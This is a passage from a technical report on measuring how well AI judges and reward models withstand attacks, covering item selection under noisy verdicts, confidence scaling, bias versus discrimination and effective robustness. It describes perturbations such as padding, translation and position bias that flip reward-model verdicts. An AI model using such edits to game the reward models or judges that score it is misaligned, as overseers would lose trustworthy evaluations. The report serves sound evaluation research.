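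*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) sets the strictest standard. An item counts as robust only if the classifier is right on every permitted variant of the text, including the original. A typical film review has about 10³¹ variants, so Jia and colleagues calculated limits on the classifier's output that hold for all of them at once. Wrong verdicts that turn right cannot improve this score, since the original must be right too. The standard is reasonable for a deterministic classifier, but a judge that guessed afresh on each variant of an item would fail that item.

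### A precedent from image recognition

Selection on a noisy measure can do a lot of damage, as a well-known case in image recognition shows. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, following ImageNet's procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs than on the original ones. The classifier that did best on the original photographs fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

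Recht and colleagues concluded that the classifiers did worse on the new photographs because those photographs were slightly harder. If years of tuning had fitted the classifiers to the original test photographs, the better classifiers should have lost more accuracy than the others. They lost slightly less, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed.

They had tried to prevent this by matching the two sets on how easily people recognised the objects. They measured ease of recognition by the share of online workers who confirmed that a photograph showed the object named in its label. With about ten workers per photograph, this share depended partly on chance.

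Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* how that noise biased the matching. The new photographs came from a large pool on Flickr, and most of the pool was probably less clear than ImageNet's photographs, which had already been filtered. When a Flickr photograph scored as high as an ImageNet one, its score was therefore more likely to be partly luck.

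They compare this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few of the fair coins will come up heads every time and look identical to the rigged ones. Telling them apart requires new flips, because their first ten results are the same.

Engstrom and colleagues collected fresh counts, with 40 workers for each photograph. The new set had scored slightly higher than ImageNet in the original counts, 73% to 71%, but scored lower in the fresh ones, 80.7% to 85.2%. Both sets' scores rose, probably because of changes such as stricter screening of the workers, so the team also repeated the selection on the original data, using five workers per photograph, and checked it with the workers they had held out. The selecting workers' average was 2–3% too high.

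They then estimated how much of the accuracy gap remained once they allowed for the bias.

| Method | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original matching | 11.7 points |
| Adjusted with the fresh counts | 5.7 points |
| Fresh counts and a standard correction for small samples | 4.6 points |
| Fresh counts and a statistical model of the noise | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

The lowest estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but using the fresh counts alone removes about half the gap. Adding workers reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. In one of the team's simplified examples, 29% of the chosen set looks like the unfiltered pool after selection with ten workers, compared with 9% with 40.

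For an evaluator, the clean runs correspond to the workers and the guessed items to the fair coins. The bias is also more direct. Recht and colleagues selected photographs by how clear they were to people, which affects a classifier's accuracy only indirectly. The attack success rate measures changes in the evaluator's verdicts on items that were selected using those same verdicts.

### Selecting and testing confidently correct items

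The solution is the same as for the coins, which is to select on one set of results and measure on another. For a judge with random variation, the procedure could be:

1. Run the judge five times on the unaltered items, alternating the order of the two responses.
2. Keep the items it judges correctly in all five runs.
3. Run it again on the kept items without an attack. Its accuracy in this run is the baseline.
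4. Run it on the same items under attack, and compare the result with the baseline.

Alternating the order excludes verdicts that come only from position bias. For each item, the baseline and attacked runs should use the same order.

A guessed item has a 1 in 32 chance of being right five times in a row. If the evaluator knows a share k of the items, the share of kept items that it really knows is

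k / (k + (1 − k)/32).

This is 78% when k is 0.1 and 97% when k is 0.5. The table shows how the selection improves with the number of clean runs, starting from 1,000 items. "Fresh accuracy" is the expected result of the baseline run.

| Right verdicts required | Kept, k = 0.1 | Known | Fresh accuracy | Kept, k = 0.5 | Known | Fresh accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 550 | 18% | 59% | 750 | 67% | 83% |
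| 3 of 3 | 213 | 47% | 74% | 563 | 89% | 94% |
| 5 of 5 | 128 | 78% | 89% | 516 | 97% | 98% |
| 7 of 7 | 107 | 93% | 97% | 504 | 99% | over 99% |

For the evaluator with k = 0.1, the baseline is 89% even on items it judged correctly five times out of five. Step 3 is easy to skip because five correct verdicts seem to make the baseline 100%, but a tester who assumed this would overstate the damage by 11 percentage points.

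With the right baseline, the selected items give a fair estimate of the attack's effect. If the attack erases 40% of the evaluator's knowledge, accuracy on the 128 items falls from 89.0% to 73.4%. This 15.6-point drop is exactly 40% of the original 39.0-point margin above chance.

The selected items also give a much clearer signal than the full set. On all 1,000 items, the same attack lowers accuracy by only 2 points. With one clean run and one attacked run, the standard error of that drop is about 2.2 points, so the tester could easily miss it. On the 128 selected items, the standard error rises to about 4.3 points, but the drop is more than three times the standard error. Removing the other 872 items improves the measurement because nearly all of them were guesses that added noise.

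The baseline run also shows whether the evaluator reliably gets the selected items right. If an evaluator has a 55% chance of being right on each item, about 50 of its 1,000 items will pass the five-run test by chance, but it will be right on only about 55% of those in the fresh baseline run. The tester would then know that this evaluator has no confidently correct items to attack.

Ayyagari notes that the share of items on which a judge ever changes its verdict grows with the number of runs, so testers can compare evaluators only if they run each one the same number of times. Ayyagari also warns that repeated requests may not be fully independent, because a cloud service may store some replies and return them again, and a repeated copy of a stored verdict adds no information. To avoid this, Ayyagari suggests adding a short neutral string to each request so that no two are identical.

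### Evaluators that repeat every verdict

A reward model gives the same score each time it runs on the same text, so harmless edits can replace repeated runs. One way is to keep only the items that the model judges correctly on the original text and on four edited versions, measure the baseline on a fifth edited version, and then apply the attack.

The reward model that scores text by an arbitrary formula would pass this test on only about 1 item in 32, and its accuracy on the fifth edit would be about 50%. The edits should be of different kinds, such as a paraphrase, a change of layout and a few typos, because five paraphrases from one language model may be too similar to count as separate tests.

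A quicker way is to keep the correct items with the widest margins. This also needs a fresh edit for the baseline, because the arbitrary formula produces some wide margins too.

The cut-off for confidently correct items should be a rank, such as the widest quarter of margins, rather than a fixed margin. When Su and colleagues required attacks on image classifiers to win by a set amount, the success rate against one classifier was close to zero, although other measures showed that it was among the most vulnerable they tested. They explain that classifiers produce scores over different ranges, so the same gap is harder to reach on some than on others. Reward models differ in the same way, so a margin of 2 could be wide for one and ordinary for another.

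Neither method can distinguish knowledge from a reliable shortcut. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on a public human preference dataset after swapping the labels on some of the pairs. With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about which response was better, and accuracy fell to chance. The models' scores still correlated with response length (0.39).

A model that simply prefers the longer response would probably have wide margins on many pairs whose responses differ greatly in length. The longer response would happen to be better in about half of those pairs, and most harmless edits would leave the verdict unchanged. A tester who selected correct items could therefore collect many stable, wide-margin verdicts from a model that had learned nothing about quality. An attack that padded the worse responses could then flip these verdicts and seem to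 destroy a great deal of knowledge.

### Few items, easy items and confident errors

The selection leaves few items when the evaluator is weak. With k = 0.1 and five runs, a tester needs about 3,100 pairs to keep 400. Requiring several evaluators to be right on the same items reduces the number further. Su and colleagues checked their results on the images that all 18 classifiers got right, which left 327 of 1,000. Their weakest classifier was right on only 41.5% of ImageNet, so requiring it alone to be right would have removed more than half the images. The results agreed with those from the main experiment, where each classifier had its own set of images.

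Confidently correct items are also the easy ones. *Aligning to Illusions* similarly calls the pairs with the highest margins easy and those with the lowest hard. Attacks overturn close verdicts first, so the damage on confidently correct items will usually understate the damage elsewhere. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, a judge gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 40 of 50 items and changed its verdict only on the other ten. Close calls like these often decide which of two similar models ranks higher.

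The selected items therefore cannot replace the full set. They show whether the attack can overturn verdicts that the evaluator normally gets right, while the accuracies on the full set show how useful the evaluator remains. If an attack lowers accuracy on the full set without changing the confident verdicts, it has probably affected the close calls. A tester can check this by repeating the clean and attacked runs on those items.

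A more serious objection is that the procedure discards every confident error. For example, the evaluator that is always right on 550 of the 1,000 items and always wrong on the other 450 passes the five-run test on all 550, and its fresh accuracy on them is 100%. This result doesn't show that the evaluator is wrong just as consistently on the other 450 items.

The tester can deal with this by selecting on confidence alone, keeping every item with five identical verdicts, right or wrong, and counting changes in both directions. The next table shows the result for two evaluators, each with a clean accuracy of 55% on 1,000 items. For the evaluator that always judges 10% of items correctly and guesses the rest, the tester keeps 156 items: the 100 it always gets right, 28 it guessed right all five times and 28 it guessed wrong all five times. For the evaluator with stable errors, the tester keeps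 all 1,000.

| Evaluator and run | Right turned wrong | Wrong turned right |
|---|---|---|
| Knows 10%, another clean run | 14 | 14 |
| Knows 10%, attack erases 40% of its knowledge | 34 | 14 |
| Stable errors, another clean run | 0 | 0 |
| Stable errors, attack garbles 40% of all items | 110 | 90 |
| Stable errors, attack erases 40% of its knowledge only | 110 | 0 |

For the guessing evaluator, the clean run shows that 14 changes in each direction are noise, which leaves 20 right verdicts that the attack turned wrong. For the evaluator with stable errors, the last two rows would be the same if the tester had kept only correct items, since the success rate is 110/550, or 20%, in both. But the garbling attack lowers accuracy by 2 points and the other attack lowers it by 11, because the garbling attack also turns more wrong verdicts right.

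Selecting on confidence removes most of the bias from lucky guesses, since a guessed item is as likely to get five wrong verdicts as five right ones, but a separate baseline run is still needed. If the evaluator had a 55% chance of being right on every item, five right verdicts would be more likely than five wrong ones, and 73% of the unanimous verdicts would be right. A fresh run on the same items would give 55%.

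This selection would also expose the reward model that had learned only to prefer length, because its accuracy on its most confident items, those with the widest margins, would be close to 50% before any attack.

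## Reward margins, confidence and accuracy below chance

Reward margins can identify items that an evaluator judges correctly and with confidence. They can also measure how much an attack weakens a verdict, even when the verdict doesn't change.

In an example from *RM-Bench*, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scores three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one gets 4.48. A copy with one wrong word, "entanglement" instead of "superposition", gets 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer gets 4.66. The model ranks the correct answer above the first wrong one by 0.01 and below the second by 0.18, so its accuracy on the two pairs is 50%. Margins of 3 and −3 would give the same accuracy, although almost any edit could reverse a margin of 0.01.

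Confidence puts the margin m on a scale from 0 to 1, using the logistic function:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

Confidence is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the better response. It is 50.2% for the first pair and 45.5% for the second. If an attack cuts a margin from 3 to 0.5, confidence falls from 95% to 62% and the verdict stays the same. If another attack moves a margin from 0.1 to −0.1, confidence falls only from 52.5% to 47.5%, but the verdict flips. A flip rate counts only the second change, although the first is much larger.

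### Testing for a loss of confidence

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used confidence to test whether reward models have systematic weaknesses. They applied ten changes to pairs from *RM-Bench*. Five alter the prompt: quotation marks for emphasis, extra spaces around punctuation, an irrelevant username, an irrelevant web link, and typing errors. Five alter the responses: synonyms, added length, Markdown formatting, translation, and translation combined with added length and formatting.

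For each pair, they subtract the confidence after the change from the confidence before it, which gives a drop d. Comparing each pair with itself keeps the differences between easy and hard pairs out of the result. From N pairs they calculate

effect size = mean of d / standard deviation of d, and t = effect size × √N.

A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain t. If the change had no systematic effect, each d would be as likely to be positive as negative. Zang and colleagues therefore flip the signs of the drops at random, recalculate t, and repeat this B times. If c of the random values are at least as large as the observed t, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). With B = 999 and c = 9, the p-value is 0.01. A reward model fails if the p-value is below a chosen level, such as 0.05, and the effect size exceeds a tolerance set by the tester.

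They tested 26 reward models, which makes 260 tests on each set of items. If no change had any effect, about 13 of the 260 would reach p < 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported weaknesses. It sorts L p-values, compares the kth smallest with 0.05 × k/L, and reports every result up to the largest k that passes. With ten tests, the limit for the third smallest p-value is 0.015. Zang and colleagues divide each limit by the estimated probability that the change being tested has no effect. If that probability is one half, the limit in this example rises to 0.03.

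On the chat items, translation significantly lowered confidence in 22 models, synonyms in 20, extra spaces around punctuation in three, and quotation marks in two. The largest effect size for translation was 0.74. Zang and colleagues count 21 failing models, although their table shows at least one significant loss for 22. Some of the drops in confidence from synonyms may be justified, because a wrong chat response can differ from the right one by a single word, and replacing that word could make the error less clear.

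They also tested whether the effect sizes predict training outcomes. They took five reward models with low risk and five with high risk, and used each to train two language models, one on clean data and one on altered data. GPT-5 then compared the two on 100 prompts. The higher a reward model's risk, the less often the language model trained on altered data won (rank correlation of −0.88). Choosing reward models from the two extremes probably made this correlation stronger than it would be across all 26.

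### What happens with a weak evaluator

Zang and colleagues found that reward models were robust on mathematics and code but fragile on chat and safety. They conclude that reward models are more robust when a task has objective answers. Another possible reason is that reward models have lower clean accuracy on mathematics and code to begin with. The 20 best reward models in the original *RM-Bench* results averaged 54% on code, 60% on mathematics, 64% on chat and 88% on safety. Zang and colleagues cite one of these models, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, as an example of exceptional robustness on code and vulnerability on safety. Its clean accuracy was 54.8% on code and 88.7% on safety, so it had little accuracy above chance to lose on code.

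Low accuracy can't fully explain the pattern, since average accuracy is similar on mathematics and chat but the models were much more fragile on chat. But it would produce a similar pattern even if robustness were the same. Suppose an evaluator has 95% confidence on the items it can judge. On the others, its confidence averages 50% and shifts randomly when the text changes, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. An attack lowers its confidence to 50% on 40% of the items it can judge.

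| | Knows 90% of items | Knows 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in confidence | 16.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Effect size | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| t on 129 pairs | 8.2 | 1.0 |

The attack erases the same share of each evaluator's knowledge, but only the strong evaluator fails the test. The effect size is smaller for the weak evaluator because it starts with less confidence and its guesses add to the spread.

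Random noise makes the comparison even more unequal. If an edit is equally likely to raise or lower a margin of 3 by 2, confidence becomes either 99% or 73%. The average is 86%, down from 95% before the edit. At a margin of 0, the gains and losses cancel, so average confidence stays at 50%. An edit that only adds noise can therefore make a strong evaluator appear to have a systematic weakness, but have no visible effect on an evaluator that guesses.

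In the published results, the reward model tulu-2-dpo-13b had no significant loss under any of the ten changes to the chat items, though its average accuracy on *RM-Bench* is only 63.8%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had significant losses under six, but its average accuracy is 92.8%, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). A developer choosing by the number of failures would take tulu-2-dpo-13b. Effect sizes and p-values can't show which model would pick more right answers after translation, so the developer would also need attacked accuracy.

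The training experiment has a similar gap. It compares each language model with another trained with the same reward model, so a reward model that provided no useful training signal in either setting would produce a win rate near 50% and appear robust.

### Confidence depends on the scale of the rewards

If a developer doubles every score a reward model gives, every ranking stays the same, but confidence changes. Doubling the scores can also reverse the apparent effect of an attack. In the next table, the attack lowers the margin on one pair from 3 to 1 and raises it on another from 0.2 to 0.8.

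| | Original rewards | Doubled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, before and after | 95.3%, 73.1% | 99.8%, 88.1% |
| Pair 2, before and after | 55.0%, 69.0% | 59.9%, 83.2% |
| Average, before and after | 75.1%, 71.1% | 79.8%, 85.6% |

The attack lowers confidence by 4 points on the original reward scale but raises it by 6 points on the doubled scale, even though the rankings are the same. Confidence changes little near 100%, so doubling the scale shrinks the loss on the first pair and enlarges the gain on the second.

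The scale is a practical problem because Zang and colleagues compare reward models that produce their scores in different ways. Most output a score directly. Others are language models that developers trained on preferences with a method called DPO, and their score is

β × log(probability of the response / its probability under a reference model),

where β is a constant from the training. Zang and colleagues include β in this ratio, but *RM-Bench* leaves it out, which makes no difference to accuracy. With a β of 0.1, though, a margin of 3 becomes 0.3, and confidence falls from 95% to 57%. Training on the Bradley–Terry model does give the scale some meaning, because it pushes confidence toward the share of labels that favour a response. It does not guarantee that the match holds on new data.

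Dividing the average drop in confidence by the standard deviation of the drops removes some of the dependence on scale, but it can make a small, uniform drop look larger than a big, variable one. If an attack lowers one evaluator's confidence by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the effect size is 5. If it lowers another's by 20 points, with a standard deviation of 40, the effect size is only 0.5. Similarly, if an attack lowers confidence by the same amount on 10% of items and leaves the rest unchanged, the effect size is 0.33 whether those items lose 90 points or 1. A tester should always report the average drop alongside the effect size.

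A simple way to put evaluators on one scale is to divide each evaluator's margins by the standard deviation of its clean margins. Doubling an evaluator's rewards then leaves its scaled margins unchanged. But this assumes that a typical margin means an equally strong preference in every evaluator, which is doubtful for weak ones. After scaling, a reward model that scored text by an arbitrary formula would have the same typical margin as an excellent one.

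It is better to match confidence to accuracy. On a separate set of clean pairs, the tester finds the number s for which

1 / (1 + exp(−m/s))

best fits the labels, so that verdicts given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The tester then uses the same s for the clean and attacked runs. Doubling the rewards doubles s and cancels out. If an evaluator is right on 55% of pairs and all its margins are 2 in size, s is about 10, and its confidence in each verdict falls from 88% to 55%. For a pure guesser every confidence becomes 50%, which is correct.

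This method assumes that wider margins go with more reliable verdicts, and that the separate pairs resemble the ones under attack. It also needs many pairs when the evaluator is weak, because small errors in the measured accuracy then change s a lot. In the example, s would be 25 if the measured accuracy were 52% and 6 if it were 58%. The weak evaluator still has less confidence to lose after rescaling, so its average drop should be reported with the clean average, just as a drop in accuracy should be reported with the clean accuracy.

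### Evaluators that are reliably wrong

An evaluator that has lost all information about which answer is right scores 50% on balanced pairs. To score well below that, it has to respond to something that tends to accompany the wrong answer, so its verdicts still carry information. One reward model in *reWordBench* was right 10% of the time under misleading code comments, and reversing its verdicts would have made them right 90% of the time.

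*RM-Bench* provides the best-known case of accuracy below chance. GPT-4o wrote both the right and wrong responses for most of its 1,327 prompts, so the evaluator can't simply prefer the stronger writer. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the top-ranked reward model in 2024, scored 46.6% on the hard pairings, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

That figure is an average over four subjects, which is why it looks like guessing. The model scored 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on code, so chat and safety must have averaged about 64%. With 529 mathematics prompts, a guesser would usually score between 46% and 54%. The model did reliably worse than guessing on both mathematics and code.

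Reversing all its verdicts would make it wrong on most of the easy pairings, where it scored 89.0%. Reversal helps only when something else shows which verdicts are wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* applies this idea to training labels. Its curation process set aside about 14 million of 40 million preference pairs, partly because their labels disagreed with other evaluators. The developers then swapped the labels on the discarded pairs they judged to be the wrong way round and added those pairs to the training data. In their tests on an earlier version of the data, adding swapped pairs improved the reward model at every stage.

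Their experimental model, trained with swapped pairs, scores 93.5% on the hard pairings, which appears to be the best published result. The main version, trained without swapped pairs, scores 86.5%. Below-chance accuracy on this test is therefore no longer typical of the best evaluators. A general language model can also do well overall without any training as a judge. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), such a model writes its own criteria for each pair and averages 93.0% over all the pairings, compared with 96.0% for the experimental reward model.

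### Separating discrimination from bias

Signal detection theory can describe misdirection. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the mid-twentieth century, partly to study how well radar operators could tell real echoes from noise. It separates discrimination, which is how well someone can tell two things apart, from bias, a tendency to give one answer regardless. An operator who starts reporting every faint echo raises more false alarms, even if their eyesight hasn't changed.

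For a pairwise evaluator, suppose each margin is the sum of a discrimination D, a bias B and random noise. D always favours the better response. B favours whichever response comes first, so it helps when the better response is first and hurts when it is second. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, accuracy is Φ(D + B) on pairs where the bias helps and Φ(D − B) where it hurts. Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. Writing z for the value of x that gives a particular accuracy,

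D = (z when bias helps + z when it hurts) / 2, and B = (z when bias helps − z when it hurts) / 2.

Suppose a judge scores 80% in both orders, so its D is 0.84 and its B is 0. An attack then makes the judge favour the first response, raising B to 0.84 but leaving D unchanged.

| | Better response first | Better response second | Accuracy | D | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.84 | 0 |
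| Attack that adds bias | 95% | 50% | 73% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Attack that adds confusion | 73% | 73% | 73% | 0.60 | 0 |

Both attacks lower accuracy by 7 points, but the tester can undo only one of them. If the judge gives scores and the noise for a pair is the same in both orders, averaging the margins from the two orders cancels the bias and restores accuracy to 80%, while the confused judge stays at 73%.

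Bias is harder to correct when a judge gives verdicts without scores. *Open Rubric System* accepts a preference only if the judge gives it in both orders, and otherwise records a tie. The biased judge would then be right on 50% of pairs, wrong on 5% and undecided on 45%. If each tie counts as half a point, its accuracy is still 73%, although more than 90% of its remaining preferences are right.

For a judge that starts at 55%, the same bias lowers overall accuracy by only 1.5 points, to 53.5%, but the judge scores 83% when the better response is first and 24% when it is second. Because a weak judge is less able to tell the responses apart, more of its verdicts follow position, and the gains in one order offset most of the losses in the other. Reporting accuracy separately for each order reveals the effect.

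On *RM-Bench*, the bias comes from elaborate style instead of position, and favours the right response in the easy pairings and the wrong one in the hard pairings. The next table applies the formulas to published accuracies.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | D | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.35 | −0.16 |
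| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, experimental | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 1.75 | 0.23 |

Hard accuracy is below 50% whenever B is larger than D. SOLAR has a negative B because it slightly prefers the plainer response, and it beats the 2024 leader on the hard pairings despite having less discrimination.

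The two Gemma rows come from *Patterning in Practice*, which weights each training pair by its estimated effect on the easy, normal and hard results, and then retrains the reward model. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and easy accuracy fell by 14.0. Accuracy on the normal pairings, where the styles match, fell by only 1.5 points. Retraining reduced bias by about two-thirds but made the model no better at recognising right answers. The experimental Skywork model has about as much bias as the retrained Gemma model and more than four times the discrimination.

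These values are approximate, because the accuracies average over subjects in which the models perform very differently. The normal pairings provide a check, since accuracy there should be Φ(D). In every row, the formula's prediction is slightly too low but within about 4 points of the measured accuracy.

To separate an evaluator's bias from its ability to discriminate under an attack, a tester needs pairs on which the attack favors the better response as well as pairs on which it favors the worse one. For a padding attack, this means padding the better response in one run and the worse response in another. A tester who pads only the worse response will see accuracy fall, but can't tell whether the evaluator has become less able to distinguish better responses from worse ones or has started to favor longer ones.

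## Comparing evaluators that start from different accuracies

If an attack lowers a strong evaluator's accuracy by 18 points and a weak one's by 2, the weak one may have withstood the attack better, or it may only have had less accuracy to lose. We often cannot tell which from the accuracies alone, because the answer can depend on the scale the tester uses to measure the loss.

### Points, ratios and log-odds

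Suppose an attack lowers a strong evaluator's accuracy on balanced pairs from 95% to 85%, and a weak one's from 70% to 60%.

| Scale | Strong evaluator's loss | Weak evaluator's loss | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 10 points | 10 points | Equal |
| Relative drop | 10.5% | 14.3% | Weak |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | 22% | 50% | Weak |
| Drop in log-odds | 1.21 | 0.44 | Strong |

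The log-odds of an accuracy a are ln(a/(1 − a)), which is 0 at 50% and rises without limit as a approaches 100%. This scale magnifies changes near 100%. Falling from 95% to 85% triples the number of errors, while falling from 70% to 60% increases it by only a third.

Equal damage means something different on each scale. Two evaluators lose the same share of their above-chance accuracy if the attack erases the same share of their knowledge. Assuming that each evaluator has one typical margin and its accuracy follows the Bradley–Terry formula, they lose the same log-odds if the attack subtracts the same amount from their margins. Subtracting 1 would then lower the strong evaluator from 95% to 87% and the weak one from 70% to 46%.

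The scale can change the conclusion with real models too. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compares models' scores on an established reading test with their scores on four new ones. On one new test, each extra point on the original test went with 1.36 extra points on the new one, so stronger models lost less. On the probit scale, which replaces each score with its z value on the bell curve, the slope was 0.95, so stronger models lost slightly more. Switching to the probit scale moved the slope from above 1 to below 1 on three of the four new tests.

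### Differences that no change of scale can remove

Psychologists have the same problem when they compare how fast people forget. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagines an experiment in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds, having learned it under one of two conditions. Recall falls further in the second condition, but this doesn't establish that forgetting is faster there, because recall is only an indirect sign of how much information remains in memory. Loftus draws four rising curves that could link the two. For the same recall figures, forgetting is faster in the second condition under two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions under another, and slower in the second condition under the last.

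Statisticians call this kind of difference an interaction, because the effect of one factor (here, time) depends on another (the learning condition). Loftus's rule is that an interaction survives every order-preserving change of scale only if it involves a crossover, because such a change can alter the gaps between scores but not their order. With two evaluators and one attack, a crossover means that the attack either reverses which evaluator is more accurate or makes one evaluator better and the other worse.

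The reward models in *reWordBench* show each outcome. On the difficult chat items, the ordinary model started ahead of the paraphrase-trained one and finished behind it, so it lost more on any scale. On the safety items, it started and finished ahead. It lost more by every metric calculated earlier, but some other scale could reverse that.

Some of the remaining cases can be settled by assuming that each further increase in discrimination adds less accuracy than the one before. This holds in the signal detection model for an unbiased evaluator above 50%. Loftus shows that under any curve of this kind, if two evaluators lose equal amounts of accuracy, the one that started higher lost more of the underlying quantity. The strong evaluator in the table therefore lost more discrimination, although it lost a smaller share of its above-chance accuracy. The assumption would not have settled the comparison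 if the weak evaluator had lost more points.

If an attack lowers the strong evaluator's accuracy and leaves the weak one's unchanged, the difference between them survives any change of scale. But Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, warn against relying on such results when performance is at chance or near its maximum, because small changes there are hard to detect. For example, an evaluator that scores 52% before and after an attack may have lost most of its ability to judge correctly.

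Few researchers seem to know about this problem. Wagenmakers and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 100 people, mostly psychology students and staff, and only four recognised an interaction that a change of scale could remove. The researchers also classified 66 interactions from one journal's 2008 volume, and found only four that no change of scale could remove.

### Effective robustness

Another approach is to estimate how much accuracy a model usually keeps, given its starting accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one classifier that falls from 80% to 75% on new photographs and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate, but 76% is disappointing for a classifier that started at 90%.

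To find out what to expect, they tested 204 image classifiers. Of these, 78 were standard models, trained on ImageNet without any special method for improving robustness. For each standard model, they plotted accuracy on a set of new photographs against accuracy on ImageNet, converted both to log-odds, and fitted a straight line:

log-odds of expected accuracy = A × log-odds of clean accuracy + B.

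Converting the result back to a percentage gives the expected accuracy. Effective robustness is the actual accuracy minus the expected one, in percentage points.

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) gives A = 0.9225 and B = −0.4896 for one such line, which relates accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on the replacement test set that Recht and colleagues built. On this line, a classifier with 80% clean accuracy should score 68.8% on the replacement set, and one with 90% should score 82.3%. If the two classifiers in the example were tested on this set, their effective robustness would be +6.2 and −6.3 points.

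The line fitted that test set almost perfectly. Recht and colleagues suggest an explanation in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a level of skill. If the difficulties follow a bell curve on both test sets, the classifiers' accuracies on the two sets fall on a straight line when plotted against each other on the probit scale, which is very similar to log-odds.

The accurate classifiers well above the line were mainly those trained on far more data than the rest, and even their advantage was small, at most 2.1 points. Most methods designed to improve robustness made no difference once Taori and colleagues controlled for clean accuracy.

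### Relative robustness and the choice of reference

A model can rise above the line by becoming worse on clean inputs. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the modified model's accuracy on the shifted test minus the original model's. A useful change should improve both effective and relative robustness. On a test that uses the worst of several neighbouring video frames, classifiers trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. But the versions built on ResNet-50, a common design, had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so the ordinary model would have been the better choice for this test.

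In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2020), one reviewer objected to this measure because "the correct baseline to use for a given model is not specified", and asked what the baseline should be when the change is a new architecture. The reviewer also doubted that a straight line on the log-odds scale would fit every future test set. Another reviewer replied that researchers could be expected to check the fit, and that a bad fit might itself be an interesting finding.

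*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) shows how much the choice of reference matters. Bunzel calculated how far the clean accuracy of 186 image classifiers trained to resist attacks fell short of that of ordinary classifiers. The gaps below are averages in percentage points for three of his four groups.

| Reference | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary classifier | −12.0 | −29.5 | −17.9 |
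| Best by the same year | −11.9 | −29.4 | −17.8 |
| Median ordinary classifier | −11.4 | −24.3 | −9.5 |
| Same or similar architecture | −7.6 | −17.5 | −8.5 |

Robust training reduces accuracy more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 if the baseline is the best ordinary classifier, but less if the baseline is the median one. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the training, because a leading classifier may also be larger or trained on more data.

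Matching by architecture comes closest, but about half of Bunzel's matches use a related architecture because no one had published a figure for the exact one. On CIFAR-100, keeping only the ten exact matches reduces the gap from 17.5 to 14.0 points. Some of that reduction may come from averaging over a different set of models.

The natural reference for a defended evaluator is the same evaluator without the defence, with the same base model, training data and instructions. *reWordBench* had such a pair, and the paraphrase-trained model's relative robustness was +3.6 points on its difficult chat items and −2.2 on safety items. Relative robustness cannot be used to compare two commercial judges from different companies, because they have no such reference.

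### Differences in training

The expected accuracy also depends on which test counts as clean. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the clean test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the clean test was drawn from YFCC. Each group did worse on the clean test that didn't match its training, which lowered its expected accuracy and made its actual accuracy on the shifted test look high by comparison.

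To solve this, they predict the shifted accuracy from both clean tests together. The YFCC models' average advantage then fell from 2.6 points to 0.8. For models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, it fell from 6.0 points to zero.

Comparisons of reward models could mislead in the same way. A reward model trained on pairs much like those in the clean test will have high clean accuracy, and another trained on different data may look more robust only because its clean accuracy is lower. Using two clean tests would help, but Shi and colleagues point out that their method requires knowing what each model was trained on, which developers of commercial judges seldom publish.

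Effective robustness can also be temporary. Andreassen and colleagues measured it repeatedly while they fine-tuned classifiers that had already trained on other images. It rose and then faded, even as accuracy on both the clean and the shifted tests continued to improve. It disappeared on the replacement ImageNet test, though some remained on two others. None of the remedies they tried preserved it at high accuracy. A model taken from the peak would have more effective robustness than one trained to the end, but it would make more mistakes on both tests.

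### The curve near chance

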